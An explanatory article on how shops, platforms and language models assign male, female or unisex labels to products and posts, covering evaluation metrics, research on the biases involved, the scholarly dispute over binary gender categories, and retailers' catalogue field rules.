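# Gender labels assigned to posts and products by language models: how they work, their biases and the dispute over them

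## What a gender label on content is

A gender label is a value such as male, female, neutral or unisex attached to a piece of content, for example a product in an online shop or a post on a social platform. Sellers enter many of these labels by hand, and shops and platforms also use machine-learning models to fill them in from the title, description and pictures. Their software then uses the labels to help sort, recommend and advertise the content. The label describes the content, so guessing a particular shopper's gender is a separate task, though both tasks draw on the same associations between products and genders. *The LLM Wears Prada* (2025) studies the second task by giving a model someone's shopping cart.

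### One sweatshirt, five questions

Take a plain grey hooded sweatshirt on a shop's website. Suppose that the woman who runs the shop wrote the listing, and that the photo shows a man wearing the sweatshirt. The manufacturer cut it for men and used men's sizes. The shop's sales records show 55 women among every 100 buyers. It would suit more or less anyone who likes a loose fit. "Is this male or female?" now has at least five readings, with different answers:

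- Who wrote the listing? A woman.
- Who appears in the picture? A man. This is the depicted gender, the one that viewers or a model attribute to a person in an image.
- Whom did the maker intend it for? Men.
- Who actually buys it? Both, with slightly more women.
- Whom would it suit? Anyone.

So "male" correctly describes the picture and the maker's intention, but not the author. A system that stores a single value can record the answer to only one of these questions. The last three are especially easy to confuse because they all concern audience gender, meaning the gender of the people the content is meant for or likely to interest.

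The sweatshirt example is invented, but the answers can differ in real data too. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (2016) found that men and women on the fiction site Wattpad wrote very similar characters, and that the gender stereotypes in a story could not predict its author's gender.

The gender of the people in a product's photos is a weak guide to the gender of its buyers. Wan, Ni and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Marketing Bias in Product Recommendations*, used face-detection software to sort Amazon electronics by depicted gender. Women wrote 52% of the reviews for products whose photos showed only women (34,259, against 31,587 from men) and about 46% for products whose photos showed only men. The difference is statistically significant, but guessing the buyers' gender from the photo would still be wrong nearly half the time. Product descriptions gave even less reason for a label. Wan and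 colleagues read the descriptions of 100 products and found gender implications in four, none of which strictly ruled out customers of the other gender.

Amazon's data do not include the reviewers' gender, so for these figures Wan and colleagues inferred it from whether each person had bought mostly men's or mostly women's clothing, and dropped the people in between. They therefore used one gender label, the clothing department, to check another. This works only to the extent that people shop in their "own" department, and some do not. In a survey by the fashion publisher Highsnobiety, reported by the trade news site Fashion Dive, 60% of the men said they had bought womenswear and 76% of the women said they had bought menswear. Highsnobiety gives a sample of 396 for what looks like the same survey. The respondents were what the publisher calls "cultural pioneers", people who take up new luxury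 brands and ideas early, so the figures for the general public are probably lower. Having bought something from the other department once also does not mean that a person usually shops there.

Whom a product would suit is the hardest of the five to check. Sales records leave out people who would have liked the product but never considered it, perhaps because of how the seller presented it. Wan and colleagues describe an armband that anyone could wear but the seller advertises only with pictures of men. If women pass it over for that reason, most buyers will be men, and the sales figures will seem to confirm that it is a men's product.

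Commercial catalogues mostly go by the maker's or seller's intention, at least in their written definitions. According to Google's *Gender [gender]*, a help page, merchants who list clothing on Google state the gender that each product is "designed for". GS1 Australia's *Target Consumer Gender*, a product data field, has nearly the same definition, and Meta's *Reference* for shop catalogues uses "targeted towards". Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their pages to search engines, separates two of the five questions. Its *suggestedGender* field is for the intended audience, and its *gender* field is for the gender of a person or fictional character. When objectors questioned the audience fields in 2012, Egor Antonov of the search company Yandex called them "just a hint" in a message that Brickley (2012) quotes.

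Once the label exists, shoppers can filter by it, and Google also uses it to standardise the sizes it shows and to match products to searches. Meta's catalogues supply its shops and its advertisements. For recommendation, Mane, Sundaresan and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Attribute Assignment Using A Multimodal Neural Graph*, a patent application assigned to Walmart, describe a model that fills in missing labels and a web page that then recommends items with the same label as the one a shopper has picked. (A patent application is not evidence that Walmart runs the system.)

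### Trained classifiers and prompted models

Models assign gender labels in two main ways. The older way is to train a classifier, a model that picks one value from a fixed list. Developers collect a large number of products that already have a label and treat that label, called the reference label, as the correct answer. Software turns each title, description or photo into numbers, from which the classifier computes a probability for each possible label. When the reference label gets a low probability, training adjusts the classifier's internal weights to raise it. After many rounds, the weights reflect which features, such as the word "boyfriend" in a title or a pink background, tended to go with which label. A feature that moves a model towards one label is called a cue. Developers then test the classifier on items that they kept out of the training.

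Sometimes a gender label is a by-product of sorting products into categories. *Atlas* (2019) trained models to place clothing in a shop's category tree from the photo alone. Its example path goes from "Clothing & Accessories" to "Men", "Winterwear" and then "Sweatshirts & Hoodies". A model that files the grey sweatshirt there has also labelled it male.

The cues can also be less obvious than a department name. *How-to Guides for Specific Audiences* (2023) built simple classifiers to predict which audience a wikiHow guide addresses, such as women or men, kids or teens. The classifiers succeeded in many cases because guides for each group differ systematically in style and content as well as topic.

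Only the reference labels determine which of the five questions a classifier answers. It learns to approximate manufacturers' intentions if the labels came from manufacturers, or annotators' impressions if annotators recorded their own. *A Survey on Fairness of Large Language Models in E-Commerce* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) names such subjective labels as a significant source of gender bias.

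The newer way is to prompt a general language model. Its developer has already trained it on a very large body of text, so nobody needs to collect labelled products. The user writes a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language, and adds the product's description. A vision-language model also accepts pictures. (Fine-tuning is a middle course, in which developers train a general model further on examples of the task.) *AutoPKG* (2026), for instance, includes a prompt that instructs a model to work out a product's attributes and their values from its description. The sample product is a "Big Boys' Short Sleeve 85 Shirt", so the title states the gender. The title of the grey sweatshirt contains no such word, so a model that has to choose a gender will rely on whatever its training text associated with hooded sweatshirts.

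With a prompted model, the wording of the prompt determines what the label means. Changing "designed for" to "would suit" changes the correct answer for the sweatshirt from male to unisex. Researchers do not always keep the wording consistent. *SNS-Bench-VL* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests built from social media posts, prompts models to say which gender a post is "more suitable for", but describes the same test as being about whose attention the post attracts.

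### How researchers score the labels

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's label matches the reference label. Accuracy can overstate how good a model is when one label is very common. *Product Characterisation towards Personalisation* (2018), on models that fill in attributes for a fashion retailer, reports 94.6% accuracy for predicting a product's price range, but a model that always chose the most common of the three ranges would have scored 84.3%.

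A confusion matrix gives more detail. For each reference label, this table shows how many times the model gave each possible label. The one below uses invented numbers for 100 garments.

| Reference label | Model answered male | Model answered female | Model answered unisex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 38 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Female | 2 | 48 | 0 | 50 |
| Unisex | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The correct answers on the diagonal are 38, 48 and 2, for an accuracy of 88%. Still, the model missed eight of the ten unisex garments and labeled six of them male. These errors have little effect on accuracy because unisex garments are rare.

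Macro F1 is a score that gives the rare label equal weight. It starts from two numbers for each label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that were correct, and recall is the share of the items with that reference label that the model found. For unisex, precision is 2 out of 2, or 1, and recall is 2 out of 10, or 0.2. F1 combines the two so that a low value on either one pulls the result down:

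F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 0.33 for unisex, 0.88 for male and 0.94 for female. Macro F1, the unweighted average of the three, is 0.72, well below the accuracy of 88%. Some papers instead report a weighted F1, in which common labels count for more. Here that would be 0.86, which would again mostly hide the poor result for unisex garments.

Neither kind of F1 shows the direction of the errors, which matters a good deal for questions of bias. SUFE's *Tailored for All?*, a newsletter article about research on gender-fluid fashion, describes how researchers ran an image classifier on more than 200,000 product photos from the online retailer Farfetch. The classifier labelled 7.1% of the womenswear as menswear and 5.3% of the menswear as womenswear. Overall accuracy must therefore lie between about 93% and 95%, but that figure alone would have hidden the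 difference. The researchers suspected that gender-fluid designs would be hard for the model to classify, so some of the "errors" may be garments that do fall between menswear and womenswear, rather than mistakes in the ordinary sense.

All these scores measure only agreement with the reference labels. If the reference label for the grey sweatshirt is male because the manufacturer cut it for men, a model that answers unisex is marked wrong, even though the sweatshirt would suit both men and women.

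### Base rates and stereotypes

People who defend gender labels often point out that men and women buy different things, which is sometimes true. It is therefore useful to distinguish base rates from stereotypes. A base rate is the actual share of men, women or others among the people who buy or read something. A stereotype is a generalisation about a gender that a person or a model applies to a case regardless of its facts.

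*Shopping trends* (Shah, 2025) reports YouGov survey figures showing that 26% of women and 17% of men in Britain shop for clothes at least once a month. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, about 60% of these frequent shoppers are women. A labeller that knows only that a post addresses people who buy clothes every month can sensibly estimate that 60% of its audience will be women. The label "female" is much cruder because it leaves out the other 40%.

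The gap is even smaller for the sweatshirt. In the same survey, 36% of men and 32% of women said they do not follow trends and prefer to feel comfortable in their clothes. On the same assumption, that is about 53 men for every 47 women. Someone who labels comfortable clothing male on these grounds is relying on a difference of four percentage points.

A base rate becomes a stereotype when it overrides better evidence. Suppose a sweatshirt's description reads "unisex, sizes XS to 4XL" and a model still labels it male because it has a hood. If the model was asked whom the maker intended it for, that label is a stereotype, even if men buy most hooded sweatshirts.

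Base rates also depend on the platform. *She's Reddit* (2018) found that participants in Reddit forums on music, television, films and books were at least two thirds male. Most of those topics seemed fairly neutral, and the paper attributes the imbalance to Reddit's mostly male user base. A platform with mostly female users could easily show the reverse for the same topics.

Counts taken from text need even more care. *How-to Guides for Specific Audiences* reports that wikiHow guides name women as their audience more than four times as often as they name men. This count shows whom the writers address but not how many men read the guides, and a model that learns from the text alone has no readership figures.

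## The categories male, female and neutral, and the dispute over them

Shops find the categories male, female and neutral or unisex convenient, but scholars of gender and computing have criticised nearly every part of the scheme. Most of their criticism, though, concerns software that labels people. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on search engines and recommender systems from 2017 to 2021 and found 73 papers that used a gender variable. The variable mainly described the users in 52 of these papers, and mainly described the material itself, such as documents or song lyrics, in only 15.

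### The case for the labels

The practical argument starts with clothing. Manufacturers cut many garments differently for men and women, and a shopper who knows which cut fits can skip half the catalogue with one filter. Used this way, "male" on a shirt describes its cut, much like a collar size describes its neck. A woman who prefers men's shirts needs the label to find them, just as a man does.

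Labels may also make recommendations more relevant. Before anyone has bought a new product, a gender label is one of the few clues to who might want it. *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) quotes an earlier paper that makes a similar argument about word associations. That paper treats it as expected that "beard" goes with male nouns and "bikini" with female ones, and argues that "preserving such gender biases would be useful" for a recommendation system.

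A recommender can pick up gender even if nobody enters a label. Pinney and colleagues note that early work on matrix factorisation, which describes each film by a few numbers computed from viewers' ratings, illustrated the method with a scale running from films "geared toward females" to films for males. A defender of labels can reply to critics that a written label at least lets people see and correct such a pattern.

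Gender data are also necessary for checking whether a system is fair. Pinney and colleagues describe an audit in which Spotify compared the artists it recommended with the artists that users found for themselves. The recommendations contained a slightly higher proportion of female artists, and recommending more of them went along with more listening to female artists later on. Nobody could have found this out without a record of the artists' gender. (That record answers the question of who made the music, which is separate from the question of whom it is for.)

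The last argument is that a label can record how people perceive a piece of content. "Most readers find this post feminine" is a claim about readers, which researchers can test by asking them, and not about the writer's identity or who ought to read the post. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, accepts this kind of label for people when perception is what is being studied. For example, a researcher studying whether a teacher treats boys and girls differently may need to know which pupils the teacher takes to be boys.

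### What the critics object to

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 research papers on software that guesses people's gender from photographs or videos. About 95% of the papers treated gender as having exactly two values, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as visible in the body. These assumptions do not fit trans people, whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth. Non-binary people, who are not simply men or women, have no correct value in a two-value system.

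Keyes's main argument is that a trans person's gender contradicts what society assumed, so the person's own knowledge of it has to count for more than anyone else's judgement. Software that analyses faces can therefore only assign a gender, not recognise one. Making the software more accurate or adding trans people to the training data would not change this, because the software would still assign their gender for them.

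Keyes also shows how researchers can treat a guess as a fact. One paper that used such software to study social media reported the software's average confidence, about 95%, as a sign that the results were reliable. But that figure measures only how firmly the software applied its own categories. Another paper compared the guesses with words that Twitter users had chosen for their profiles, such as "husband" or "mother". The guesses matched these words for 82% of the women and 86% of the men.

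Larson, who writes about text, is less absolute and argues that different theories of gender suit different projects. Even the everyday idea of two bodily categories can be useful, for example in a study of how people think about their own gender. Larson asks researchers to state their theory, use gender only when their question requires it, explain how they assigned each label, respect the people they ask to describe themselves, and treat self-description as the standard for labeling people.

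One of Larson's examples involves products. In a 2010 study of Twitter, researchers inferred the gender of 1,000 users by starting from accounts connected with sororities, fraternities and men's and women's hygiene products. They then trained a model to predict the users' gender from their tweets. The products' gender labels therefore helped determine which gender the researchers assigned to people, and a model that learned from those people would tend to confirm the product labels. Larson borrows the phrase "house of mirrors" for this sort of research.

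Devinney and colleagues read 176 papers on gender bias in two batches. Of the 126 papers in the older batch, 118 considered only men and women, as did 41 of the 50 in the newer one. About half the papers in each batch never clearly defined gender. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reviewed 304 papers and also found that most treated gender as binary. Part of the reason seems to be inertia, since new datasets will probably keep two genders to match the old ones. One paper that Devinney and colleagues quote assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets".

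They respond to the argument about beards and bikinis by saying that a statistical association is a poor guide to an individual. Some women have facial hair, and a trans person may be hurt by an advertisement that gets their gender wrong. Devinney and colleagues draw on the philosopher Judith Butler's theory of gender performativity, which describes gender as something people do, through repeated acts that others interpret differently at different times and places. On this view no object is male or female in itself, and a gender label on a perfume records a convention that can change. Larson mentions a 1974 psychological questionnaire that scored people as masculine or feminine on traits such as self-reliance and sympathy. Under the same scoring, women's masculinity scores rose steadily over 15 years as their lives changed. The gender labels in a catalogue could similarly go out of date.

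### From people to products

Keyes's central argument concerns labels that contradict a person's own knowledge of their gender, so it does not apply to a sweatshirt's label itself. The description "cut for men" can be true of a sweatshirt.

The dispute also arises when software matches labelled products with people. Keyes cites a proposal for billboards that show cars when a man walks past and dresses when a woman does. A trans man who sees the billboard switch to dresses learns that the software has classed him as a woman. The insult depends on two labels, one on him and one on the dresses. Keyes expects shopping recommendations to be worse, because so many products are labelled "for men" or "for women".

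An example from Pinney and colleagues suggests that gender labels are weakest for products like porridge, which, unlike clothes, have no cut for the label to describe. They discuss a system that Kentucky Fried Chicken and the technology company Baidu offered at 300 restaurants in Beijing, which scanned customers' faces and suggested meals. According to Baidu, it might suggest a chicken hamburger with wings and cola to a man in his early twenties, and porridge and soybean milk to a woman in her fifties. Pinney and colleagues call the recommendations spurious.

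The omission of non-binary people matters more for some content than for others. A "unisex" label is adequate for a non-binary shopper who wants a sweatshirt and does not care about departments. But none of the three categories fits a post that advises non-binary people on how to tell an employer about their pronouns. "Male" and "female" are both wrong, and "neutral" wrongly suggests that the post is for a general readership.

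The complaint about guesses also applies to products. A catalogue may list a product as "male" because the manufacturer used a men's pattern or because a model detected a man in the photo. Once both kinds of label are in the same field, nobody can tell them apart. Larson asks researchers to explain how they assigned their labels, and a catalogue could do the same with a second field that records where each value came from. Circularity is also a risk, as when Wan and colleagues inferred the gender of Amazon reviewers from the clothing department they bought from.

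Keyes suggests that designers ask whether the thing needs a gender and whether gender is really the variable they want. For products, it often isn't. A shopper who filters by "women's" may be looking for a narrower shoulder, and a recommender that marks a post about curly hair as female could have marked it as being about curly hair. Keyes notes that advertisers have already begun to move from demographic groups towards interests and behaviour. However, people do search for "men's sweatshirt", and a shop that has removed "men's" from its catalogue will serve them poorly. This is a good reason to keep the labels that makers state, but a much weaker reason to have a model invent labels for everything else.

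### The Oxford audit of language models

If a model assigns the labels, it matters what it has learned about gender in general. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) tested this using three requirements drawn from Butler's work: a model should keep gender separate from biological sex, treat every term for a gender as meaningful, and not attach harmful stereotypes to any of them.

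Hafner and colleagues tested 16 publicly available models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families, ranging from 60.5 million to 70.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and computed the probability of "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (a term from Indigenous North American cultures). They used ten sex characteristics, five typically male and five typically female. For comparison, they also tried 47 random nouns for things that are not human, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse".

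To compare two probabilities they used the log probability ratio:

log P(A) − log P(B)

The result is positive if A is more probable than B and negative if A is less probable. Suppose a model gives "a man" a probability of 0.005 after "estrogen" and 0.020 after "testosterone" (invented numbers). With natural logarithms, the result for estrogen against testosterone is about −1.39, so "a man" is a quarter as probable after "estrogen" as after "testosterone".

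In all ten contexts, every model gave its highest probability to "a man" or "a woman". The largest Llama and Mistral models chose the conventional one of the two every time. The largest T5 model gave all five other terms a lower probability than a typical random noun, and Mixtral, the largest Mistral model, did the same for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". Hafner and colleagues conclude that some models may not have learned that these words refer to people.

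They also gave each model an overall score for how strongly it favoured conventional pairings of sex and gender over all others. Scores ranged from 0.42 for the smallest model to 3.22 for Mixtral, which has 46.7 billion parameters. Larger models tended to score higher (the rank correlation between size and score was 0.89), and the largest model in each family scored higher than the smallest.

Some of that score probably reflects how common the words are. "A man" is a far more frequent phrase than "genderfluid", so it would be more probable after almost any beginning. The comparison between testosterone and estrogen avoids this problem because it keeps the word the same and changes only the context. It still showed a clear pattern for "a man" and "a woman", and that pattern was more consistent in larger models. The results for the other terms were inconsistent.

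A second set of sentences took the form "The person who is nonbinary has", followed by one of 110 illnesses. Compared with "a man", the trans and non-binary terms consistently shifted the models towards mental illnesses and away from physical ones. With "a woman" the same shift appeared in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral.

A defender of the models could say that the link between testosterone and men reflects a base rate, since most people with high testosterone are men. This is partly fair, but the test sentence says only "has testosterone", which is also true of women. The illness results are harder to defend. Hafner and colleagues did not compare them with medical statistics, but they point out that some associations are plainly spurious. For example, GPT-2 assigned coronavirus a lower probability for every trans and non-binary term.

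This evidence is indirect for gender labels on content. The sentences were in English and about people, and none of the models had to label a product. A model choosing from "male, female, unisex" may well choose "unisex" even if it would rarely produce the word "genderqueer" on its own. The models are also old, since even the newest has training data that ends in 2023. In *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, an article for general readers, Hafner argues that developers' fixes to modern models are only superficial. The audit cannot quite establish this because it tested pre-trained models before the further training that turns them into chat assistants. It does give a reason to check whether a model defaults to male or female when there is little evidence for either.

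### Rating how a text comes across

In *Feels Feminine to Me*, Chen, Falk and colleagues (2025) labelled texts by how people perceived their style. They collected 510 English texts from blogs, online conversations and a set of short stories, and asked people to rate the style of each as very feminine (1), somewhat feminine (2), neutral (3), somewhat masculine (4) or very masculine (5). Each text got ten independent ratings, 5,100 in total. The 130 raters all lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. There were 51 women, 50 men and 17 non-binary people, and 12 raters preferred not to state their gender.

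The raters did not agree much. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance, was 0.22. On average, two raters of the same text chose the same option 27.5% of the time, compared with about 22% expected by chance given how often raters used each option. Agreement rose to 0.31 among the roughly one-third of ratings that people were very confident about. When ten of the raters repeated the task six months later, they agreed with their earlier ratings moderately well (0.51 on a similar scale). Individual impressions therefore seem fairly stable, at least among those ten, even though they differ from person to person.

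Women tended to rate texts as more feminine, and men and non-binary raters as more masculine, but the effect was small. In one analysis, the raters' background and the source of the text together explained only about 3% of the variation in ratings. This rose to 28% when the analysis also accounted for differences between individual texts and raters.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the cues behind the ratings. Words of joy, pronouns and interjections such as "wow" were associated with feminine ratings, and a direct, commanding tone with masculine ones. These features explained 11% of the difference between feminine and masculine ratings, 12% between feminine and neutral, and only 4% between neutral and masculine. Readers may partly see a masculine style as the ordinary way to write, though the study did not test this.

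Perceived style was a poor guide to the author's gender. Among the 254 texts by men, 94 had a majority rating on the feminine side and only 71 on the masculine side. This supports the defenders' claim that a perception label and an identity label are different things, and it means that nobody should infer one from the other.

Rating perception answers Keyes on one point, since the label no longer overrides what people know about their own gender. It can also answer the complaint about guesses, as long as the label reports the full result. "Four of ten American raters found this feminine" is a fact, but shortening it to "feminine" leaves out the six who did not. Chen and colleagues therefore analyse the whole spread of ratings instead of reducing it to one correct answer.

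Asking people what feels feminine does not answer the complaint about stereotypes, because their answers tend to reflect stereotypes. After people in a pilot study found the task confusing, Chen and colleagues added short descriptions and examples of each style to the instructions, which they acknowledge may have influenced the ratings. They also concede that a scale from feminine to masculine leaves out much of the diversity of gender, and that models trained on such data could reinforce stereotypes.

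Labelling a post as feminine-sounding does little harm in a study of style. But if a platform uses that label to show the post mainly to women, it is treating how the post sounds as a guide to who would want to read it, and the ratings contain no evidence about that. The ratings also cover only writing style, and people would presumably agree far more about how to label a product with "men's" in its title.

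### Three meanings of "neutral"

Adding a neutral option looks like an easy remedy for a list with only two values. But people use the word for at least three different situations:

- The content suits everyone. A plain umbrella is an example.
- There is no evidence either way. A listing that reads "Item 4471, good condition" and has no picture could be for anyone, or it could be a maternity dress.
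- The cues point in opposite directions. A jacket may have "men's" in its title and a women's size chart.

These cases call for different responses. The shop can show the umbrella to every customer. It should ask the seller of item 4471 for a description, and until then the model would do better to abstain, meaning give no label. The jacket's listing probably contains a mistake that a person should correct. Cues can also conflict without any mistake, as in a post that is half about wedding dresses and half about beard care. If all of these are labeled "unisex", the maternity dress appears among products for everyone but not when someone filters for women's clothes.

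Merging the meanings also hides errors when researchers test a model. Here are invented results for 60 items whose reference label is neutral:

| Reason for the neutral label | Items | Model A answered neutral | Model B answered neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits everyone | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| No evidence | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Conflicting cues | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 60 | 36 | 36 |

Both models have the same recall on neutral items, 60%, but they make different errors. Model A assigns a gender to most of the products that suit everyone, which is the stereotyping that critics worry about. Model B assigns a gender when there is no evidence of one. A developer who sees only this overall figure cannot tell which problem to fix.

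The research on gender bias has the same difficulty. Devinney and colleagues used a single code, "neutral", for papers that had a category for mixed groups or unknowns. In an earlier project on news texts, they had created a category for people who were neither men nor women, but it contained mostly groups of men and women because the texts hardly mentioned non-binary people. They noticed this in time and collected other texts. They also cite a scheme for labelling dialogue that has separate values for neutral and unknown, which would solve the problem with item 4471 but not with the jacket. One experiment has gone further and given models a separate "ambiguous" label.

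A scale that runs from feminine to masculine makes the confusion worse, because everything that is not clearly one or the other has to go at the midpoint. The ratings that Chen and colleagues collected averaged 2.99, almost exactly neutral, although 72% of them were not neutral. A text that five people call very feminine and five call very masculine averages 3, as does a text that all ten call neutral. Asking separately whether something would suit men and whether it would suit women, with "don't know" as a possible answer to each, would distinguish the umbrella from item 4471.

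## How shops label products

Most gender labels on products start as one field in a form. To sell through Google, Meta or Amazon, a merchant sends a data file with a row for each product and columns for price, colour, size and gender. The companies' rules determine which labels the gender column can contain, and a model may later fill in any cells left empty.

### The gender field

Google's *Gender [gender]* allows the values male, female and unisex. Merchants can give only one per product and must write it in English, whatever language their shop uses. Google requires the gender field for free listings of clothing and accessories, and for Shopping ads for those products in Brazil, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The field is optional for 16 kinds of accessory, including shoelaces, keychains, handkerchiefs and spurs. Google says merchants should also fill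 it in when a product comes in separate versions by gender, such as a smartwatch with a men's and a women's model. Google's parallel page for manufacturers only recommends the field for such products.

Google has no gender value for clothes designed for non-binary people, so it suggests that merchants put "Non-binary fit" or "Gender-affirming" in the title or description. Shoppers can find these terms by searching, but the gender filter still uses only the three values.

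Meta has the same three values and, as of November 2026, marks the field as required for every product it applies to. But a product without a gender value still uploads, while one without a price may not. Meta can also take product data from tags on a shop's web pages, and it says the gender tag there "determines gender for sizing". So "male" can mean that a product is aimed at men in the data file, and that it uses men's sizes on the web page.

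For shoes, Amazon's *Guidance for Complex Attributes* requires a field called Target Gender, "the gender for which the product is intended", with the choices male, female and unisex. A vendor who picks unisex for adult shoes has to supply both men's and women's sizes, so that customers see something like "7 UK Men/ 6 UK Women". This is sensible for shoes, but it means unisex takes the most work to fill in, and some vendors may avoid it for that reason.

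Some sellers find these forms a burden. One seller, replying to Amazon's forum notice *New size attributes now available for Listing Apparel products*, about rules that began in February 2021, complained that the tool for editing many products at once did not work for Target Gender and some other fields, and that each style took around 160 clicks. Another asked when Amazon would add a unisex category, because sellers still had to choose "Male" or "Female" for the browse node, the place in the category tree where shoppers find a product. Both complaints are anonymous, and Amazon may have changed the forms since, but they show that a shop can record gender in two places and that "unisex" may be available in only one of them. Meta's category list also includes gender. One of its sample paths goes through "Women's Clothing" to "Tops & T-Shirts".

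OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, a newer specification for how merchants send the company their product data, has more careful rules for missing values. Gender is optional and takes the usual three values. OpenAI treats a blank cell or any other entry as no gender supplied, and tells merchants to leave out a value they do not know rather than write "unknown". This distinguishes products that suit everyone from products nobody has labelled. However, a blank field may still mean either that the product needs no gender, like an umbrella, or that the seller forgot to fill it in, for example for a maternity dress.

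In all four cases the merchant supplies the value, and the gender field does not record whether a person or a model chose it.

### What sellers write about girls and boys

If the field is empty, a model has to use the rest of the listing, which is mostly text written by sellers. Pessach and Poblete, who both worked at Amazon, studied this text in *Gender Representation Across Online Retail Products* (2024), using about 8.9 million English-language products from the company's internal catalogue in June 2022.

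They selected the products by words in the title. A title with "girl" or "girls" and no mention of boys put a product in the girls' group, and the boys', women's and men's groups worked the same way. Titles that named both genders, or used words such as "kids", "toddlers" or "unisex", went into an inclusive group for children or for adults. The shares came out as follows:

| Products | Girls or women | Boys or men | Inclusive |
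|---|---|---|---|
| Children's | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Adults' | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| All | 48% | 25% | 27% |

The paper gives 28% for inclusive adult products, which is probably a misprint for 18%. The row adds up to 110% as printed, and 18% would bring it to 100% and also fit the totals for the whole sample.

Sellers named girls more than twice as often as boys. This may be because they are more likely to mention girls, rather than because shops stock twice as many products for them. For example, a seller may list a toy truck without saying it is for boys.

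The balance varied a lot by category. Among children's products, titles in video games and sports leaned furthest towards boys, and those in beauty and jewellery leaned furthest towards girls. Among toys, the titles of vehicles and toy guns mentioned boys most often, while those of dolls' clothes and craft kits mentioned girls. Swings, board games and puzzles were more often inclusive. The most common entries in the colour field included black, navy, "camo gray" and "shark" for boys, and pink, rose, gold and "mermaid" for girls.

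Pessach and Poblete also looked for the most distinctive words, which are common in one group and rare in the others. Girls' products had "princess", "unicorn", "purse" and "jewelry". Boys' products had "dinosaur", "truck", "construction" and "speed". The inclusive group had "educational toy", "wooden", "sensory" and "learning". A classifier trained on such listings would use these words as cues.

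The adult products were less predictable. Men's titles were relatively common in video games, car products and watches, and women's in beauty, jewellery and luggage. But women's titles were also relatively common in electronics and cameras, possibly because sellers add "for women" mainly where they think buyers would otherwise assume a product is for men. The study did not test this explanation.

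The researchers searched the adult products for job titles from ESCO, a European classification of occupations and skills. "Nurse" was about 15 times as common in women's products as in men's, and "teacher" about four times. "Carpenter" was about 30 times as common in men's products, and "barber" about 12 times. The paper is unclear about what its percentages are shares of, so the ratios are safer to use. Some results didn't follow the stereotype. "Doctor" was nearly twice as common in women's products and "accountant" about ten times, while "scientist" was roughly even. Tool products mostly mentioned men, but tools for nurses mostly mentioned women.

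Comparing skills is less informative than it looks. For adults, Pessach and Poblete took the skills that ESCO lists as essential for each occupation they had found, so "providing health care" leans towards women largely because "nurse" does. For toys, they searched the text directly for skills. The leading skills for girls included "compassion" and "empathy", and those for boys included "critical thinking" and "problem solving". However, the girls' list also had "creativity" and the boys' list had "creative thinking", which are nearly the same skill.

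### The products the study left out

All these figures cover only products whose titles contain one of the chosen words. Pessach and Poblete left out products that mention no gender, which they describe as the vast majority of the catalogue. They also missed titles that signal gender with other words, such as "lady" or "girly".

Taking gender labels from product titles can strongly bias a classifier. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 children's backpacks. Sixty titles include "for girls", 25 include "for boys", 15 include "for kids" and 900 include none of these. A developer who takes the labels from the titles has 100 backpacks to train on, and 60% of them are labelled for girls, compared with 6% in the whole shop. When the developer runs the classifier on the other 900, whose sellers saw no reason to mention gender, it will tend to label them female because most of its training examples were.

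Adding the inclusive group to the training data only partly helps. The group contains products whose sellers deliberately wrote "unisex" or "boys and girls", or who wrote "kids" without thinking about gender. A plain backpack with none of these words may not resemble either kind of product.

### Measuring the associations with WEAT

Pessach and Poblete trained word embeddings on the text about children's toys to find out what a model might absorb from it. These embeddings represent each word as a list of 300 numbers. The training method, Word2Vec, adjusts the numbers so that words with similar neighbours in the text have similar lists. They trained one embedding on the text for all the toys in the sample and another on the text for the inclusive toys alone.

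They compared the two using WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test. It needs two sets of target words, such as female words ("girl", "she") and male words ("boy", "he"), and two sets of attribute words, such as beauty terms ("fashion", "jewellery") and technical terms ("robotic", "building block"). The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each target word w, the test computes:

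s(w) = average similarity to the beauty terms − average similarity to the technical terms

The score is then:

WEAT = sum of s(w) over the female words − sum of s(w) over the male words

In an example with invented numbers and one word on each side, "girl" has a similarity of 0.60 to the beauty terms and 0.30 to the technical terms, so its s is 0.30. "Boy" has similarities of 0.35 and 0.55, so its s is −0.20. The score is 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50. If both words were closer to the beauty terms by the same amount, the score would be 0, because WEAT measures only the difference between the genders.

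Pessach and Poblete ran three such comparisons: social against science and engineering skills, beauty against technical products, and "cute" against "cool" adjectives. The average score was 1.17 for the embedding trained on all the toys and 0.60 for the one trained on inclusive toys. A common variant of WEAT divides by the spread of the individual s values, and Pessach and Poblete do not state which variant they used, so the scores are more useful compared with each other than on their own. Gender differences also shrank for single terms. The gap between the similarity of "STEM toys" to "girl" and to "boy" fell from 0.169 to 0.039.

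Part of this fall probably comes from how the inclusive group was put together. Many of its titles contain both "boys" and "girls", often side by side, and Word2Vec gives similar numbers to words that share neighbours. The similarity between "girl" and "boy" rose from 0.795 to 0.877. The inclusive embedding was also trained on much less text, and the paper does not describe a control of equal size. Still, a score of 0.60 is well above zero, so choosing inclusive listings did not remove the associations.

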